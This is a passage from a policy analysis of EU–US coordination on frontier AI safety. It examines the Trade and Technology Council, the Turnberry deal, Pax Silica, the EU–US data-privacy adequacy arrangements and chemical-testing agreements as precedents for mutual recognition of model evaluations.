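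Officials also signed a research arrangement in January 2023, under which American science agencies and Commission departments would use AI on problems such as extreme weather, emergency response and electricity grids. Fifteen months later the chairs reported "substantial progress by defining critical milestones for deliverables" in several of these fields, meaning that the working groups had decided what they wanted to produce. The research has little to do with the safety of frontier models, though it may be valuable.

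The Leuven statement comes closest to the pathogen example in its passage on biotechnology, not the one on AI. The chairs acknowledged that combining advanced biotechnology with AI creates risks and committed to "work toward mechanisms" to safeguard biotechnology equipment that could also be used as a weapon. They did not mention testing AI models for biological misuse.

The last project, a dialogue between the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), was the most relevant to frontier AI. The two bodies, whose leaders had already briefed each other on how they worked, agreed in Leuven to set up the dialogue to cover benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends. At the first session, in July 2024, they discussed watermarks for AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure and AI for weather modelling. None of these is a test that a frontier developer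 has to pass, though they are reasonable subjects for a first meeting between two new organisations.

This was an exchange of information, the weakest degree of coordination. It could still have met the standard for success if either body had demanded a new safeguard or accepted a test result because of something it learned from the other. There is no public sign that this happened. But confidential exchanges would leave few traces, so the dialogue may have done more good than outsiders can see.

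### What the TTC managed in other fields

Assessments of the TTC have become less hopeful. Engler offered praise in 2023, when the roadmap was a few months old, but by 2026 Calcara doubted that the council would return in its old form. The council's record outside AI helps explain what such a forum can do.

Some of its other projects went further. The White House text says the two sides helped create shared international standards for charging electric lorries at very high power. A manufacturer that builds to such a standard can sell the same equipment on both continents. The two sides also set up an early-warning system for semiconductor supply-chain shortages and used it to monitor the markets for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Under another arrangement, they told each other about subsidies to chip factories. The chairs planned to extend both arrangements for three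 years.

Limiting how much help a model may give with a pathogen is a much more political decision than agreeing on a plug or reporting a metal shortage. Engineers can tell whether a plug fits, and manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic lose money if it doesn't. Officials can report a shortage without deciding how much risk the public should bear. Neither project required a legislature to change its position. On AI, the European Parliament and the member states were still arguing in 2022 and 2023 about whether to regulate general-purpose models at all.

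The TTC was also short of time. The AI Office and the American institute were only a few months old when ministers met in Leuven, so for most of the council's existence neither side had anyone whose main job was to test frontier models. The chairs connected the two bodies almost as soon as they could, nine months before Donald Trump returned to office.

His administration has never convened the TTC. The chairs had written in Leuven that they "reaffirm the importance of the TTC" and would adapt it, but the council was not based on a treaty, and the next administration had no obligation to take part. The TTC is best described as dormant. Its glossary and roadmap still exist, but ministers no longer meet to review whether anyone uses them.

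### What the Turnberry deal says about technology

The Turnberry deal of July 2025 did not create a new technology council. EU trade ministers still meet the US Trade Representative, most recently on 30 November 2026, but these meetings cover trade as a whole.

The joint statement of 21 August 2025 is more specific about telecoms charges than about AI rules. The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. Both sides agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. They also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but did not specify which barriers or who would decide whether a barrier was justified.

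The main passage on AI is about hardware. The EU said it intended to buy "at least $40 billion" worth of American AI chips, a figure that Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* also cites. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep sensitive technology from leaking to countries both sides distrust. The US said it would try to make chip exports to Europe easier once those requirements were in place.

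This passage is closer to harmonisation than anything the TTC attempted on AI, and the EU would adopt the American standard. But the requirements govern who can get advanced technology. They could overlap with model-weight security, since a data centre that protects its chips well may also protect the models running on them, but they would not require developers to test models or report accidents.

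The two sides soon disagreed about what the EU had promised. *All the trade promises* (Gijs, Munster and colleagues, 2026) lists easing technology regulation and cooperating on AI among the commitments that von der Leyen and Trump made in Scotland. The Commission maintains that its laws on online platforms were never part of the deal. The word "unjustified" in the text allows both readings. The US can call the AI Act an unjustified barrier, and the Commission can reply that all its laws are justified and need no change.

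On 24 November 2025, after meeting EU ministers in Brussels, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the US could settle the dispute over steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules to Washington's satisfaction. Teresa Ribera, the EU commissioner responsible for competition, called this blackmail. The quarrel over digital rules was mostly about online platforms, but Lutnick was clearly trying to trade tariff concessions for regulatory ones.

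The European Parliament stopped work on the tariff legislation in January 2026, after Trump threatened several European countries with new tariffs over Greenland, and passed it in June by 440 votes to 151. The legislation cut European tariffs and did not change any digital law, so the large majority does not show that Parliament accepted the American reading. The delay does show a weakness of using trade deals for regulation, because an unrelated dispute held up the legislation. A shared protocol for testing AI models could stall in the same way if it were part of such a deal.

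Gijs and colleagues report that by July 2026 many of the Turnberry promises were proving hard to keep, and that some had never been realistic. One example they give is von der Leyen's pledge that European companies would buy $750 billion worth of American energy by 2028. A government that signs such promises may not feel strongly bound by a vague one about digital barriers or about cooperating on AI safety.

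### The June 2026 access order

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order on national security grounds that led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newest models, including for customers in Europe. No European authority had a vote on the order, and Europeans who had built products on the models lost access to the models.

American authorities do not need a transatlantic agreement to affect which AI models Europeans use, because most frontier developers are American and have to obey them. They can now order a developer to cut Europeans off from a model, and only the US can reverse that order. The European Commission can now take a model off the European market, but EU law does not let it make a foreign company supply one.

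Von der Leyen responded with her appeal for partnership at the G7 summit on 17 June and did not threaten to retaliate.

The episode illustrates what a working forum could add. If Washington restricts a model because it is dangerous, the AI Office needs to know why, since other models with the same abilities may be on sale in Europe. If the reason is unrelated to safety, European hospitals and companies would still benefit from notice. The TTC's early-warning system for chip shortages could have been a template. A similar system for AI would have worked only if the Commerce Department had been willing to share its reasons, and governments are reluctant to do that when they invoke national security.

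The TTC would have been a natural place to discuss such an order because the commerce secretary co-chaired it, but a secretary who knows a foreign partner well can still choose not to consult them.

### Pax Silica

About a week after von der Leyen's appeal, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from mines and refineries to chip factories and data centres. The initiative does not cover AI safety. The US launched it in December 2025 without the EU, and Japan, South Korea, Britain and several others signed early. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* described the EU's absence as a further sign of a transatlantic rift.

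France delayed the EU's entry into Pax Silica. On 27 March 2026 the member states' representatives did not give the Commission a mandate to negotiate because France would have voted against it, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe and saw it as contradicting the EU's plans to depend less on foreign technology. By then Greece, Finland and Sweden had signed on their own. Newswav reports that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to join as a bloc to present a united front towards Washington.

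The Commission won France over with assurances. It told member states in a statement that the declaration was "not legally binding" and would leave the EU's regulatory autonomy intact, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. Joining would not affect the EU's export controls or its screening of foreign investments. The Commission also promised to consult member states before meetings and on any substantive change to the initiative. Ambassadors then approved the plan on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026).

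A senior European Commission official travelled to the US to sign the Pax Silica declaration on 23 June, Adnkronos reported two days later in *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’*. The Commission signed to secure supply chains, improve coordination among allies and create new opportunities for European business, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

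The *Pax Silica Declaration*, as posted on a Lithuanian government website, is about two pages long. It lists "frontier foundation models" among the parts of the supply chain on which partners might work together, and it says that trustworthy AI systems are essential to security. It doesn't explain how to establish whether a system is trustworthy, and it doesn't mention evaluations or incident reporting. The signatories do promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. That must have interested Europeans who had just lost access to two models, but the promise would not have stopped the Commerce Department's order because it commits the signatories only to try.

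The Commission was more worried about chips. It joined on the understanding that the joint statement of August 2025 guarantees the EU's access to advanced semiconductors, and it wanted the US to confirm that it would not restrict exports. "Guarantees" is too strong, because the statement says only that the US will try to help with exports after the EU has tightened its security rules.

Critics in Europe objected both to what the EU signed and to how it joined. *Binding Without Debating* (2026), on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, complains that the Commission published no impact assessment and the European Parliament held no debate before the authorisation. The declaration has no legal force, so "binding" is too strong a word. Still, the process was about as quick and quiet as opponents of TTIP had feared.

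Pax Silica is also much larger than a bilateral forum. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after the June summit. The group leaves out Canada and Mexico, and critics find it unfocused and centred on the US. Its spending plans suggest that supply chains are a priority. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department wants to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and has offered up to $50 million for an AI system that checks cargo, starting in Panama.

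### The November upgrade

The US tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact within five months of the EU's signature. On 15 November 2026, the US signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

EU governments had raised objections before the signing. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists vague definitions, disagreement over superintelligence terminology, and risks to the EU's regulatory autonomy. The complaint about definitions is easy to understand. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, says that "sensitive technologies" in the declaration include software and technical knowledge, and that "critical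 infrastructure" extends to digital platforms. The EU regulates digital platforms under some of its most disputed laws. If it agreed to protect them as infrastructure, an American official could later argue that fining or restricting one went against the spirit of the pact.

The declaration also proposes five working groups, including one on policies that promote innovation and one on the security and resilience of technology. Either could take up frontier AI. The security group might compare how companies protect model weights, which would be useful to both governments, but the innovation group could just as easily become a place to complain about the AI Act. Both possibilities are speculative for now, because the signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or any binding restrictions.

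It is unclear whether the EU has signed. According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign in the week after the San Francisco meeting. On 25 November, however, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a hostile commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, still described the signatories as the US and nine others. Bureaucracy Times named the same ten on 3 December. Both described the original ceremony and could have missed a later signature. But the Commission publicised its June signature within two days, and a second one would probably have attracted some notice, so the EU most likely had not signed by early December.

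### Did trade leverage change any safety rule?

The US has pressed the EU over rules for general-purpose models since before the AI Act was finalized. In October 2022, while the TTC was active, the US circulated a paper among European governments to ask for a narrower definition of AI and lighter treatment of general-purpose systems, Euractiv reported at the time. The final Act included binding duties for developers of these systems.

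The EU went ahead with its frontier safety rules during the 2025 tariff dispute with the US. The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, less than three weeks before the handshake on a trade deal at Turnberry, when it had strong reasons to avoid annoying Washington. The obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, between the handshake and the joint statement, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on schedule a year later. If the US had negotiated away the rules, one of those dates would probably have slipped.

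The AI Omnibus is the best evidence on the other side. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, five days before Lutnick's visit to Brussels. But it helped manufacturers, many of them European, and did not change the duties for frontier developers. A concession designed to please Washington would more likely have eased those duties instead.

There is even less sign of influence in the other direction. The EU could offer tens of billions of dollars in chip purchases and access to ASML's machines, but it used its bargaining power to seek lower tariffs and secure access to chips. Neither the Turnberry statement nor the Pax Silica declaration contains an American promise to test models, share CAISI's results or warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. State governments wrote the new American safety rules of 2025 and 2026 for domestic reasons.

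So far, neither the fear that a trade deal would weaken frontier safety rules nor the hope that it would strengthen them has come true. The EU's security promise on chips is a partial exception, because the EU said it would bring its requirements into line with those of the US. Both sides wanted to keep advanced technology away from the same rivals, and the EU also wanted the chips. No similar bargain exists for model evaluations, and the US government has not adopted a requirement that the EU could match.

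### Scott's account of lost trust

Poor political relations can hinder transatlantic coordination even where the two sides' rules are converging. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that the EU and US are moving closer on AI governance and children's online safety while their political relations get worse. American and European authorities have reached similar conclusions about Meta's treatment of teenagers and about Google's app store. Both sides also need an agreement on how police can obtain electronic evidence held across the Atlantic. Scott calls these areas of potential cooperation "currently non-starters", because neither side can admit in public how much they still have in common.

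Scott traces the break to the White House's unsuccessful attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, not to a technology dispute. The attempt convinced many European officials that the US had become a transactional and sometimes arbitrary ally. The Commission already wanted to rely less on foreign technology, and the crisis made it more determined. In June it proposed a package to build more chips and AI infrastructure in Europe.

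Europe cannot replace American suppliers quickly. Scott points out that its governments lack the money to match American companies and disagree about how far to go, with France keen to switch suppliers and Poland reluctant to loosen its ties to the US for defence reasons. One European government tried an open-source model from outside the EU and found unexpected biases. Europeans will therefore keep using American frontier models for some time and, whatever they think of the White House, will still need to know whether those models are safe.

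Some of this account is hard to check because it reports what policymakers say in private and draws partly on workshops that Scott ran under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous. None of the examples concerns tests of frontier models. The EU joined Pax Silica only a few months after the Greenland crisis, so a lack of trust does not prevent every agreement.

Pax Silica required very little of the EU, however, because the declaration isn't binding and the EU kept all its own controls. Relying on CAISI's safety tests would take far more trust. The medicines regulators built that kind of trust through years of audits, which they continued after the TTIP talks stalled. Scott's evidence suggests AI evaluators would find it harder to work undisturbed, since political disputes now delay work even on subjects that used to be left to specialists.

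## Evidence from data privacy

Data privacy is a useful precedent for frontier AI because EU and US laws are similarly mismatched in both areas. The EU has a general law protecting personal data, and the US has never passed one. Officials have still built three arrangements since 2000 that let American companies receive data from Europe. Trade officials are closely involved, since the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration runs the American side of the current arrangement. The EU's highest court struck down the first two and is now considering an appeal against the third.

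### How adequacy works

EU law has restricted exports of personal data since 1995. Otherwise a company could escape European privacy rules by moving its customers' records to a server abroad. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, keeps the restriction but lets the European Commission lift it for places that protect data well enough. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) notes that such an adequacy finding can cover a country, a territory, a single sector or an international organisation. The test is whether protection there is "essentially equivalent" to that in EU law.

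Once the Commission has found that a country protects data adequately, European firms can send data there without further authorisation. To send data elsewhere, they need another legal tool, often a contract with standard clauses in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The Commission can make or withdraw an adequacy decision by itself, although it negotiated at length with the United States first.

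The Commission must also consider whether the other country has an independent authority to enforce its privacy rules. The US was weak on both criteria because it had privacy laws for fields such as medical records, but no general statute and no dedicated privacy regulator. The two sides got around this by assessing companies instead of the country.

### Safe Harbor, 2000 to 2015

The Commission approved the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, on 26 July 2000. It relied on companies' public promises, enforced by a consumer protection agency, in place of a privacy statute and a privacy regulator. Suppose a hotel chain in Chicago wanted to keep its Paris bookings on a server at home. Every year it would declare to the Commerce Department that it followed a short list of privacy principles, such as telling guests how it used their data and keeping the data secure. Nobody had to inspect the chain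 first, but because its promise was public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could pursue the chain for deceiving customers if it broke that promise.

The political scientist Henry Farrell studied how officials arrived at this design in *Constructing the International Foundations of E-Commerce* (2003). The talks had looked hopeless because the Commission wanted legal protection and the Clinton administration wanted companies to regulate themselves. The American negotiator, David Aaron, then suggested that the EU accept the companies that signed up to agreed principles. Farrell argues that bargaining power alone does not explain the outcome. Through long argument, officials on each side came to see the other's system differently and found a new option. This supports the case for regular talks, but the negotiators also had a strong reason to continue, because failure could have interrupted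 data flows that thousands of companies relied on.

In *Of Privacy and Power* (2019), Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that officials and groups with access to transatlantic talks about data found allies on the other side and used the resulting deals to change policy at home, while people without access lost influence. They reject the idea that the talks were a simple contest between Europe and America. Security officials benefited especially. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US wanted European airline passenger records and bank transfer data, and European interior officials who favoured more surveillance became its partners. Privacy regulators had much less influence over those talks.

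Privacy advocates eventually won in court. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how widely American agencies intercepted internet and telephone traffic. EU Law Radar's *Case C-362/14, Schrems* explains that these revelations raised the question of whether a national privacy regulator could disregard the Commission's finding about the US. Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, had asked Ireland's regulator to stop Facebook from sending his data to the US.

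The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) declared the Safe Harbor decision invalid on 6 October 2015 in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner*, known as Schrems I. It held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications undermines the essence of the right to private life. Europeans also had no legal way to see, correct or erase the data American agencies held about them. The Commission had wrongly limited the power of national regulators to investigate complaints like Schrems's.

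The CJEU struck down Safe Harbor without needing to decide whether its privacy principles for companies were good enough. The principles bound only the companies, and American national security requirements overrode them. Negotiators had spent years on the commercial rules, but the arrangement failed because of surveillance powers that the Commerce Department did not control. Azoulai (2016), in *Institutionalizing personal data protection in times of institutional distrust*, finds it telling that two individuals set off the events that brought Safe Harbor down, when public bodies had been unable or unwilling to act.

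### Privacy Shield, 2016 to 2020

The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, on 12 July 2016, nine months after the ruling. Companies still certified themselves every year, and the FTC enforced their promises. To address surveillance, Privacy Shield mainly added an Ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about American intelligence agencies.

Schrems won again on 16 July 2020, when the CJEU struck down Privacy Shield in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland and Maximillian Schrems* (2020), or Schrems II. One problem was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies. EU law requires surveillance to be proportionate and to follow clear and precise rules, but the court found that Section 702 "does not indicate any limitations on the power it confers",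 as quoted by Privacy SOS, an American civil liberties site.

The Ombudsperson did not solve the problem of legal remedies either. According to Computer Weekly's *Schrems v Facebook European court strikes down EU US Privacy Shield agreement*, the court found no guarantee that the Ombudsperson was independent or could bind the intelligence services. Officials had created the role in response to Schrems I so that people had somewhere to complain, but the court wanted an official with the power to order an agency to delete data.

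The ruling gave companies no grace period. It left standard contractual clauses valid, provided that data sent under them received essentially equivalent protection. Companies could therefore keep transferring data during the three years before the next adequacy decision, but with more legal work and less certainty.

### The Data Privacy Framework since 2023

The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect on 10 July 2023. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part by November 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in Duball (2026), *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. They certify themselves much as companies did in 2000. The important changes are on the government side, where President Joe Biden tried to answer the CJEU's two objections with Executive Order 14086 of 7 October 2022.

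The order limits what American agencies may collect and extends privacy safeguards to people of any nationality. Agencies may collect data in bulk only for specific intelligence priorities that they cannot meet by targeting particular people. The order and a regulation from the attorney general also created the Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the executive branch rather than the judiciary.

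If a woman in Lyon suspects that American agencies have unlawfully collected her messages, she can complain to the French privacy regulator, which passes it on. A civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates and, if the agencies broke the rules, decides on a remedy. She can then ask the Review Court to examine the officer's decision. The court can impose its own remedy on the agencies, which the Ombudsperson could not do, but it will not tell her whether they collected her messages.

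Hardly anyone has used this procedure. In November 2025, more than two years after the procedure opened, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog for counter-terrorism powers, reported that the civil liberties officer had received one qualifying complaint and was still working on it (PCLOB, 2025). The board therefore could not yet certify that the system was handling complaints properly. People rarely know that an intelligence agency has collected their data, and many have probably never heard of the procedure, so the low number does not necessarily mean that few Europeans are worried. Either way, there is very little evidence from actual cases by which to judge the Review Court's independence.

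### The Latombe judgment

French MP Philippe Latombe asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the Review Court depended on the executive and that American agencies collected Europeans' data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, for reasons set out in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025). The court noted that the attorney general appoints the Review Court's judges after consulting the oversight board and can dismiss them only for a valid reason. It held that creating the Review Court by executive act rather than statute did not rule out adequacy, which requires equivalent safeguards, not identical institutions. It also read Schrems II as requiring judicial review of bulk collection after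 the event, which the Review Court could provide.

This generous reading of equivalence would help anyone trying to connect two different systems of AI rules. But the judgment covers only US law as it stood in July 2023. A critique on the blog EU Law Analysis (2025) says that the CJEU had previously judged adequacy decisions by the law and facts at the time of the challenge. The choice of date mattered because it excluded everything President Trump had done since returning to office. The General Court answered, according to its press release *Protection des données* (2025), that the Commission must keep monitoring US law and can suspend, amend or repeal its decision if the law changes.

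Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 on four grounds, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). He again challenges bulk collection and the judges' independence. He also objects that the Review Court was not established by law and that the president can secretly update the permitted purposes of bulk collection. The CJEU had not ruled by mid-November 2026, and its two earlier judgments give it ample precedent for a stricter ruling. Schrems considered Latombe's case "rather narrow" and thought a broader challenge should succeed, according to *EU-US Data Transfers*, a statement from noyb, the campaign group he founded.

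### Two American institutions lose their independence

President Trump fired Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten from the oversight board, and only one member, Beth Williams, remains. In Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, LeBlanc explains that the board needs three members to conduct business and that Williams can issue statements only in her own name. A district court held the removals unlawful in May 2025, but the appeals court put that ruling on hold (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The case was still pending in November 2026, when Hannah James of the Brennan Center for Justice published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

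The board's staff still publish reports. One in April 2026 supported Section 702, and Senator Ron Wyden dismissed it as the work of a former Trump appointee, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The General Court had relied on the board as one of several independent checks, and without a quorum the board is a much weaker check, even if its staff are right about Section 702.

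The second change affects the FTC, which all three arrangements have used to enforce companies' promises. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Schrems's group, noyb, responded the same day with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, which counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's 2023 decision. It argues that the EU treaties require independent oversight of data protection, so the Commission should withdraw the decision in an orderly way. Schrems was drafting a new legal challenge in August.

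European regulators are also concerned, though more cautious. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, wrote to the Commission on 31 July. In her letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), she points out that the adequacy decision explicitly relies on the old limits on dismissing commissioners, and asks the Commission to assess the effect of losing them. Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), think the ruling could make European courts more likely to overturn the adequacy decision.

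Officials on both sides disagree. Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Commerce Department, sees no practical effect from the ruling because the FTC can still enforce the promises companies make. Complaints also go through the company, an independent dispute body and possibly arbitration before they reach the FTC. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall said the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data, although the Commission was still assessing it.

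Greenstein is probably right about daily operations, but the legal question is whether the enforcer is independent, and an agency's level of activity doesn't settle that. Klingvall's distinction helps the Commission more, since both Schrems judgments were based on government access to data. It also means the framework now has a weakness in the part the CJEU had never struck down.

The Review Court may be safer. In *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism*, Propp and Swire reject the claim that the ruling destroys the court. One reason to agree is that *Slaughter* concerned limits that Congress had placed on the president, whereas rules the executive made for itself protect the Review Court's judges. But because the executive made those rules, a president can rewrite them without asking Congress, and could easily abolish the court.

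### Has the bridge lasted?

An adequacy decision for American companies has been in force for about 22 and a half of the 26 years since July 2000. Safe Harbor lasted 15 years, Privacy Shield four, and the current framework nearly three and a half so far. Officials replaced each invalidated arrangement, and companies used other legal tools in the gaps. Two very different systems can therefore stay connected for a long time, although companies could not safely assume that any particular arrangement would last.

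The arrangements changed what the EU accepts as proof, and a similar change would be part of success for frontier AI. They did less well at protecting Europeans' data, since the CJEU twice found that protection lacking. But the rulings led to improvements. Executive Order 14086 restrained American intelligence agencies for the benefit of foreigners, and it is hard to imagine a president signing it if the CJEU had not struck down Privacy Shield. The Commission's negotiators could truthfully say that a weak deal would not survive in court, which probably strengthened their position more than any trade concession would have.

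### What carries over to frontier AI

Certifying individual companies would suit frontier AI well because there are only a few developers and the US has no general federal AI law for the Commission to assess. A developer could publicly certify each year that it runs an agreed biological misuse evaluation before every release, and the AI Office could accept the results. If the company lied, the FTC could act, because its power over deceptive promises is not limited to privacy. None of this would require Congress to pass an AI law.

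But self-certification is riskier for a pathogen evaluation than for hotel bookings. The FTC can act after the hotel chain breaks its promise, and the damage is usually limited, but a later penalty may be of little use if a developer runs the evaluation badly and releases a dangerous model. The AI Office would need CAISI or another competent outsider to check the tests beforehand. Safe Harbor did not provide such checks, and the medicines regulators took years to set them up.

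A decision that one side can withdraw also has advantages for a technology that changes quickly. The Commission could accept an American evaluation method for two years and drop it when better tests appeared, without renegotiating a treaty. Companies would need some warning, which they did not get when Privacy Shield suddenly ended. A fixed expiry date and a transition period would give them time to adjust, though neither could bind a court that found the decision unlawful.

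The GDPR expressly authorises the Commission to declare a foreign system adequate, but the AI Act has no equivalent procedure for frontier models. The nearest provision lets foreign bodies certify some high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but it does not cover the duties in Article 55. The AI Office can accept American test results as evidence in individual cases, but the Parliament and member states would have to amend the Act before the Commission could exempt a developer for complying with American rules.

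The pressure to reach a deal is also weaker for AI. Without an adequacy decision, every company that moves personal data to the US has to find another legal basis, so thousands of them wanted Safe Harbor and its successors. A frontier developer can sell its model in Europe by complying with the AI Act directly. The largest developers can afford that, and duplicate tests may annoy them but be too small a problem to keep ministers negotiating for two years. On the other hand, if an AI arrangement collapsed, developers could go back to complying with the AI Act directly, as long as they had kept the necessary records.

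One of the main legal problems in privacy would probably not recur in AI safety. The EU treaties require an independent authority for data protection, which is why the dismissal of an American commissioner matters to the EU. They contain no such requirement for AI safety, and the AI Office is itself part of the Commission, so the EU could hardly insist that CAISI be independent of the Commerce Department. The AI Office would still have a practical reason to care about CAISI's independence, because Europeans could trust its reports much less if a commerce secretary could tell it to soften a finding about an American developer.

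Negotiators on AI would also have to deal with powers outside their control. Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield covered what companies did with data but largely did not address American surveillance law, and both failed because of that law. An AI agreement between the Commission and the Commerce Department could cover test methods in great detail and still leave out the national security powers that the US used in June 2026 to cut off access to Anthropic's models.

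## Evidence from chemicals

Since 1981, the US and many European governments have accepted each other's laboratory tests of chemicals, while each side decides for itself which chemicals to restrict. This is narrower than an adequacy decision on data privacy, which requires the Commission to judge American protection as a whole, a judgment the CJEU has twice found to be wrong. The chemicals arrangement has lasted 45 years, even though the two sides' laws started from nearly opposite ideas about who bears the burden of proof.

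### Who has to produce the evidence

The EU adopted its main chemicals law, REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), in 2006. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and the safety data required increase with the tonnage. The Food Packaging Forum, a foundation that follows research on chemicals in packaging, gives the usual name for this principle as "no data, no market". For some of the most worrying substances, such as those that cause cancer, a company also needs permission for each use. But the authorities still bear the burden of showing that a registered substance poses an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it.

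The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden of proof on the regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Companies could keep selling the roughly 60,000 chemicals already on the market until the EPA showed that one posed an "unreasonable risk". They had to notify the agency about a new chemical, but could start making it after about 90 days if the agency did nothing. The EPA could not even order a test until it found that the chemical might be dangerous or that large amounts of it reached people or the environment, and either is often hard to show without test results.

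EU and US law on frontier AI differ in a similar way. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to produce the evidence, while the US federal government relies on companies to provide it voluntarily.

### The asbestos ban and the 2016 reform

The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 the agency banned most asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 with future benefits discounted, and cost $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers challenged the ban, and a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled for them in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

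The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic. Their main objection was that the EPA had not shown that a ban was the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately, as the act required. They ranked warning labels among the least burdensome options and a ban as the most burdensome. The EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing more, but had never worked out how many lives the options in between would save. It had also counted lives saved over only 13 years, although asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and had declined to weigh the dangers of likely substitutes, some of which cause cancer.

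Canadian producers complained that the EPA had ignored the ban's effects abroad. The court held that they had no right to sue, because the act required the agency to consider the national economy and did not mention foreign interests. No trade forum could have changed that ruling, because even if American negotiators had promised Canada a hearing, a judge would still have reviewed the ban under an act of Congress.

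Rothschild (2024), in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, recounts that the EPA gave up trying to ban chemicals under the act after this defeat, and that people long considered the law a dead letter. In 2016, Congress amended the act to remove the "least burdensome" test and require the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering cost. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) explains that the agency must now review chemicals already in use and restrict those that are too dangerous. It must also decide on each new chemical before the company can sell it.

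These changes brought American law closer to REACH, but trade diplomacy did little to cause them. Members of Congress from both parties had introduced a reform bill in May 2013, two months before the TTIP talks began.

### Both laws in 2026

American courts are still deciding how much proof the EPA needs. On 15 September 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out the agency's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, along with its finding that the solvent poses an unreasonable risk. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges required "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than agencies usually face, and said the EPA could not play down information in its files without robust justification. In May, another appeals court had faulted the agency for doing too little, telling it to tighten its limits on the flame retardant decaBDE or explain better why it should not (Borst, 2026, *Court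 orders EPA to redo Biden-era flame retardant rule*).

Asbestos also returned to the Fifth Circuit. In 2024 the EPA had banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos. Chemical companies' associations thought the ban went too far, while a union and several health groups thought it did not go far enough. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the court dismissed all their challenges on 19 November because none of them had properly shown that the rule harmed their members. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the rule the first asbestos ban under the act to survive a challenge on appeal. The judges did not consider whether the EPA had enough evidence for the ban, so the ruling gives little indication of how the next one would fare.

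Congress may change the act again. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes House and Senate drafts that would revise the law and renew the EPA's power to charge companies fees, a power due to expire on 30 September. Aidala (2026) wrote in mid-November, in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, that the fees were still unresolved and that larger changes were unlikely before the new Congress meets. The EPA has also proposed leaving some uses and exposures out of its risk evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026).

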